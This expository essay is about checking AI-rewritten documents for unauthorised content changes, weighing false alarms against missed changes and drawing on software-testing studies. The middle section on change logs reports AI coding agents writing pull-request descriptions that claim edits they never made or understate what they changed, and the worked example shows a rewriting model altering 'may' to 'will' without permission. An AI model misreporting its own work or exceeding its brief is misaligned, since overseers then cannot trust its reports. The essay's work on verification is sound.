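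Even so, a crude check can be better than none. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used the same threshold in SynPro, a successor that also turned sources into other formats, such as questions and answers. When they removed the faithfulness rewards, the average similarity of the rewordings fell from 0.75 to 0.52. The rewritten data also became less useful, closing 39 percent rather than 79 percent of the performance gap between a model trained repeatedly on a small collection and one trained on plenty of fresh text.

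### When is a high false alarm rate worth paying for?

Whether a change is worth reviewing depends on how much harm it would do if missed, compared with the time spent on needless reviews. In the first example, a reviewer has to read about 6.4 warnings to find one unauthorised change. At three minutes each, that takes about 19 minutes, so reading the warnings is worthwhile if missing the change would be worse than losing 19 minutes. The 884 accepted changes contain only two unauthorised ones, so finding one takes 442 reviews on average, or about 22 hours. Reading those as well is worthwhile only if missing a change would be worse than losing 22 hours.

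When an error in a newsletter would take only ten minutes to correct, it isn't worth reading even the changes the verifier flags. But if a rewrite changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a patient leaflet, the tenfold overdose could kill someone, so a person should check every change in the leaflet, including those the verifier accepted. For documents like this, a high false alarm rate is acceptable if it prevents even a few missed changes.

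Whether making a verifier stricter is worthwhile also depends on how rare drift is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that checked other work, with and without a detailed account of the steps behind it. Including the account cut missed errors from 1.4 percent to zero but raised false alarms from 39 to 60 percent. If half of 1,000 items are flawed, including it means 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

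If only 20 of the 1,000 items are flawed, the same change prevents an average of 0.28 missed errors and adds about 206 false alarms. To justify the change, a missed error would have to do about 735 times as much harm as a false alarm. An error that led to an overdose would still meet that threshold, but few changes to a pump manual would. The reviewer would also face 608 warnings for 20 real errors, and the calculation assumes that they read the last warning as carefully as the first.

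## How can false alarms be cut without letting changes through?

A team can cut false alarms by telling the verifier which changes the client permitted, asking the client about the rest, and measuring the verifier's errors on documents like its own. Each remedy can let unauthorised changes through if the team applies it carelessly. Much of the direct evidence comes from software, where developers also need to separate intended changes from accidental ones. Nobody seems to have tested the remedies together on rewritten prose.

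### Break the request into requirements

The simplest remedy is to give the verifier the client's request. Splitting the request into single requirements lets the verifier compare each change with a specific permission. *Edit Recommendation* describes a way to do this, which it uses to test whether models can predict a user's next edit request:

1. A model splits the request into requirements, each with a target and a change. "Use Australian addresses, remove the numbering and give me 100 entries" yields three.
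2. The model includes only what the request itself contains. A request for a more concrete answer must not become a request to add a project name.
3. The model rewords the request and checks whether the reworded version satisfies every requirement. If it doesn't, the model revises the requirements, for up to three rounds. This catches requirements that depend on the exact wording or add something the user never asked for.
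4. A model judge compares a predicted request with the real one and labels each requirement as satisfied, contradicted or absent.

The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 pairs (kappa 0.86). But it compared two short requests, which is probably easier than comparing a request with a finished document. It also ignored additions in the predicted request unless they contradicted a requirement, whereas a drift verifier has to detect extra changes.

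*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) has a model examine an edited picture and list the parts of the instruction that the edit failed to carry out, then separately list visible changes outside the instruction. A second prompt checks only the changes on the second list against the instruction again. The same two lists would work for a rewritten document.

Splitting a request into requirements can't recover permissions the client never wrote down. In *Edit Recommendation*, the median request in the test set was 41 characters long, and about half of the requests produced a single requirement. A requested change can also make others necessary. The prompt in *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) tells a model to make the requested edit, change whatever else must change to keep the document consistent, and leave unrelated parts alone. If a client lowers the pump's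 temperature limit on page 3, the warning label on page 40 has to change too, and a verifier that applies the requirements literally will flag the label change.

A verifier that reads the rewrite's requirements too loosely can miss content changes. For example, it could take "plainer English" to permit replacing "may" with "will". One safeguard is to make the verifier cite a requirement for each content change it accepts, so that a person can check whether the requirement covers the change.

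### Does stating the intention help?

Valjakka and colleagues' judges raised far fewer false alarms when the prompt allowed harmless additions, but they were marking answers to questions. Software testing is a closer parallel to checking rewrites. In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) tested a program called Testora on pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. Testora runs the old and new code on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, a language model uses the description and related messages to judge whether the developer intended the difference.

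One pull request for SciPy, a scientific library, extended a function to accept other types of array. Afterwards, the function returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same numbers. There was no reason in the description for the result to change, so Testora classified the change as unintended. Testora accepted a tiny numerical change in another function because better precision was part of the description.

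Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, of which 139 were intended and 25 were not. The table compares two prompts with the simple policy of flagging every difference:

| Method | Precision | Unintended changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every difference | 15% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one question | 24% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini, five questions | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, one question | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, five questions | 69% | 40% |

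For GPT-4o-mini, these percentages work out to about 72 false alarms with one question and 11 with five, compared with 139 for flagging everything. The single question removed about half of the false alarms and missed only two or three unintended changes. The five questions removed most of the remaining false alarms but missed ten unintended changes.

The description probably accounts for some of the first improvement, but Pradel didn't test the classifier without it, and a model might have dismissed trivial differences anyway. The further improvement with five questions is even weaker evidence, because both prompts included the description and four of the five questions were about something else, such as whether the difference was random or cosmetic. These are also old models, and newer ones might be able to reduce false alarms without missing as many additional changes.

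### Write down what is out of scope

A request describes what should change, but a verifier also needs a description of what must stay the same. In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) present ORION, a system that has a model write two lists for each altered function before it writes any tests. One lists behaviour to preserve, and the other lists behaviour the developer meant to change.

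In one example, a developer wanted a video downloader to handle dead links. The list of behaviour to preserve included downloading from working links, and a test based on that item showed that the update had broken those downloads. Fu and colleagues report that Testora missed the problem because it focused on the new handling of dead links.

On 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a fault, ORION scored 0.56 to 0.61 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of faults caught. Testora scored 0.25 to 0.29 lower. The two lists may not explain the whole difference, because ORION also selects functions and generates tests differently. These scores don't show that false alarms were rare, since flagging all 154 pull requests would catch every fault and score 0.67, even though half the flags would be false alarms. More encouragingly, ORION found nine reproducible bug candidates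 in 1,459 recently merged pull requests, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight.

Human reviewers can use a list of forbidden changes too. For *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced spelling mistakes into French test questions to see how models coped. They allowed only three kinds of edit: omitting apostrophes, removing accents, and replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They protected numbers, task headings and certain marked words. Reviewers had to reject any version with an edit outside this scope, including:

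- adding, deleting or moving whole words
- deleting letters or words that express negation
- changing a number
- replacing an expression in a way that the three allowed edits could not produce.

Three reviewers judged 420 altered versions and all agreed on 98.33 percent of them, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.969. Yu and colleagues then clarified the guidelines, mainly on how to tell a recoverable misspelling from one that affected the task. In the final ratings, the reviewers agreed on every version.

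This is a small improvement, because the reviewers had disagreed on only about seven versions. They also had guidelines from the start, so the result doesn't show how they would have done without them. If they rated the same versions again, as seems likely, the clarification may have settled only those cases. Spelling edits are also much easier to define than paraphrases, since a reviewer can check for a deleted word without deciding whether two sentences make the same claim.

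Even here, an allowed edit could change the meaning. Removing the apostrophe from "d'eux" ("of them") produces "deux" ("two"), so Yu and colleagues excluded that case. Rewriting instructions should therefore name the content to protect as well as the permitted edits. For the pump manual, they could forbid changing how certain or frequent something is said to be, or removing any warning or warranty term. A similar checklist that Kaliutau gave to model judges sharply reduced missed changes, though its effect on faithful paraphrases is unknown.

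The rewriting model should also receive the list, because fewer unneeded edits mean fewer chances for the verifier to raise a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues instructed models to preserve the original code, which helped both open-weight and commercial models.

A list of forbidden changes can cause false alarms if it is too broad. The rule "Do not change any numbers" would make the verifier flag a requested conversion to Celsius. No list covers every possible change, so the verifier still needs a way to handle changes that the brief neither permits nor forbids.

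### Give three answers instead of two

A verifier that can only accept or reject a change has to guess when the brief doesn't mention it. Three answers avoid the guess:

- Meaning kept: the wording changed but the content didn't.
- Changed with permission: the content changed, and the verifier can name the requirement that covers it.
- Changed without known permission: the content changed, and no requirement covers it.

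Changes that aren't known to be permitted go to the person who ordered the rewrite as questions. In the earlier example of 50 legitimate changes, the verifier raised eight false alarms, six of them because the brief omitted a permitted change. Those six would become questions instead. If four of them were about added definitions, one answer could settle all four, and adding it to the brief would prevent the same question next time.

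Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, provide direct evidence that it helps to ask people whether they intended a change. When automated tests showed that newly submitted code behaved differently from the old version, they sent some of the engineers responsible a short message asking this. Of the 41 cases they raised, eight were real problems, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed no more than a few minutes to dismiss an intended change.

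The wording of the question affected how long engineers took to judge a flagged change. Becker and colleagues recommend describing the old and new behaviour and asking whether the difference is expected, instead of giving the engineer a failed test to investigate. An engineer can quickly judge a value that has changed from true to false, but a reordering inside a large data structure can take orders of magnitude longer. For the pump manual, it is better to ask "The source has 'may overheat' and the rewrite has 'will get too hot'. Did you want this change?" than to show a coloured diff of the whole page.

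Becker and colleagues also had model judges screen the cases before contacting anyone. This reduced human review by about 70 percent, and the judges were right about more than 98 percent of the cases they dismissed. Nearly all the cases were false alarms, however, so dismissing every case would also have been right nearly every time. Becker and colleagues believe the screening lost no real problems, but they don't report checking this.

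The engineers had just written the code, so they could often answer from memory, but a client who ordered a rewrite of a 200-page manual may not know whether a change is safe. Sending 41 questions to one client also differs from contacting 41 engineers, because the client may tire of the questions and approve everything.

The client still has to judge unintended changes because they can be welcome. Pradel found 30 pull requests with unintended changes in behaviour, and 11 of them fixed a bug by accident. A model could likewise correct a mistake in the source without being asked, and only the client can decide whether to keep the correction.

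### Compare a change log with the diff

The rewriting model can also keep a log of every change it makes to the content. A verifier then compares the log with the differences it finds and looks more closely at any content change that wasn't logged. If a logged change doesn't appear in the rewrite, the log may be unreliable. The log can leave out rewording, since a full paraphrase rewords almost every phrase.

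The descriptions AI coding agents write for their pull requests show how logs can be inaccurate. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 of these descriptions in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* and found that 1.7 percent matched the code poorly. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. People then classified 432 full or partial mismatches. In 45.4 percent of them, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0 percent it understated the scope of the changes.

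The 1.7 percent figure may be too low, because the automatic measure found only 55 percent of the clear mismatches in a labelled sample. It used clues such as the description's length and the file types it mentioned. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally similar in meaning to the code changes. Both results are plausible, because a description can be close to the code overall and still leave out one important change.

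In a log of a rewrite's changes, an omission is more dangerous than a false claim. A verifier can easily see that a definition listed in the log is missing from the rewrite, but if it relies on the log to find content changes, it will overlook a "will" that was added without being logged.

Even a complete and accurate log shows only what the model declared, not what the client permitted. The model could correctly record that it replaced "may" with "will" to make the sentence more direct, and the change would still be unauthorised. It could also omit from the log a definition that the client had requested. The verifier should therefore use log entries to help find changes but never treat them as permission.

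Testora's method has the same weakness when the agent that changed the code also writes the description. A developer's description can be good evidence of what the developer wanted, but a verifier that relies on the agent's description lets the agent approve its own changes.

### Set the cut-off on local examples

If a verifier gives scores, the best cut-off can differ between news summaries and pump manuals, so a team should set it using labelled examples of its own documents.

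Godbole and Jia tested this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on texts from six models. They chose a cut-off using one model's labelled texts, then used it to estimate the share of unsupported claims in texts from the other five. They repeated this for each model. One method chose the cut-off that brought the flagged share closest to the labelled share. Another maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. These are the average errors in the estimates, in percentage points:

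| Texts | Cut-off left at 0.5 | Matched to the labelled share | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts based on Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the labelled share helped on all four sets. It also worked when Godbole and Jia calibrated with the model that had the fewest unsupported claims, a choice that had badly distorted their other method of correcting the estimates.

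Tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse, probably because it gives both classes equal weight even when one is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are unauthorised, and a new cut-off catches 5 percentage points more of them but flags 4 points more of the legitimate changes. Balanced accuracy rises, but the verifier catches only one more unauthorised change and raises about 39 more false alarms.

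The experiment measured the estimated total, not whether individual verdicts were right. A verifier that missed eight of the 20 unauthorised changes and raised eight false alarms would still report the correct total of 20, even though eight of its warnings would be wrong. A team that wants fewer false alarms should choose the cut-off by counting missed changes and false alarms on its sample, then deciding how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one missed change.

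Adjusting the cut-off requires enough examples of unauthorised changes to measure how many the check catches. If 2 percent of changes are unauthorised, a random sample of 500 changes contains only about ten. If the check caught nine of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. A model judge that returns only a verdict, without a score, has no cut-off to adjust.

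### Test the verifier for both errors

Planted changes can make up for the shortage of real drift, but measuring false alarms requires genuine paraphrases. Kaliutau's study is a good model for planting changes. Each record contains the original words, their replacement, the full altered sentence and the type of change. A script confirmed that the altered sentence appeared exactly once in the rewrite and checked for signs that other text had put it in quotation marks or reversed it.

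To keep a verifier from doing well simply by rejecting all heavy rewording, a test can use the same paraphrase with and without a change. For the pump manual, the cases could be:

| Passage | Correct answer | Meaning of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase with the content unchanged | Meaning kept | The verifier penalises rewording |
| Same paraphrase with a definition that the brief permits | Changed with permission | The verifier misapplies the brief |
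| Same paraphrase with a definition that the brief doesn't mention | Changed without known permission | The verifier guesses at permission |
| Same paraphrase with "will" for "may" | Changed without known permission | The verifier misses a change of commitment |
| Same paraphrase without the warranty sentence | Changed without known permission | The verifier misses an omission |

People first need to check the faithful paraphrases against their sources, or the test will count some correct warnings as false alarms. Running every case with and without the brief would also show how much the brief helps. Pradel's study did not make this comparison. Reversible edits, such as unit conversions, can also be checked by reversing them and comparing the result with the source.

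The team should set its standards before seeing the results, as Kaliutau did by requiring judges to accept at least 90 percent of the harmless controls and at most 5 percent of the outright denials. The test also needs to be fairly large, because a verifier that raises no false alarms on 100 paraphrases could still have a true rate of about 3 percent, or 29 false alarms among 980 legitimate changes. Planted changes cover only the kinds of drift that someone thought of, so the team should add real errors to the test as it finds them.

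### One passage from start to finish

Suppose the pump's manufacturer tests its verifier on 100 paraphrases from older manuals, all checked as faithful, and then on the same paraphrases with one planted change each. The manufacturer sets a cut-off that flags four of the faithful versions and 91 of the altered ones, and judges this good enough for a first check.

The client sends the pump passage with the request "Put this into plainer English, explain technical terms and use metric units." This yields three requirements:

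- Target: the wording. Change: make it plainer.
- Target: technical terms. Change: explain them.
- Target: units. Change: make them metric.

The client also lists two things as out of scope: changing how certain or frequent anything is, and removing warranty terms. The rewriting model receives the same brief and returns:

> When the air around the machine is above 35 °C, the pump will overheat. Operators often notice a burning smell first. If you smell burning, switch the pump off. The warranty doesn't cover heat damage.

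Its log lists the definition, the conversion and the new safety advice. The verifier compares the passage with the source in both directions and finds nothing missing. It then checks each change against the log and the brief:

| Change | In the log? | Covered by | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overheat" becomes "get too hot" | Not required | Plainer wording | Meaning kept |
| 95 °F becomes 35 °C | Yes | Metric units | Meaning kept |
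| Definition of ambient temperature | Yes | Explaining technical terms | Changed with permission |
| "May" becomes "will" | No | Nothing; the brief forbids it | Changed without known permission |
| Advice to switch the pump off | Yes | Nothing | Changed without known permission |

The client receives two short questions, one about "will" and one about the advice. The client rejects "will" and likes the advice, but asks an engineer to confirm that switching the pump off is safe. The engineer does, and the client adds a line to the brief that allows safety advice an engineer has approved. The model then restores "may", and a word-by-word diff between its two versions shows that nothing else has changed.
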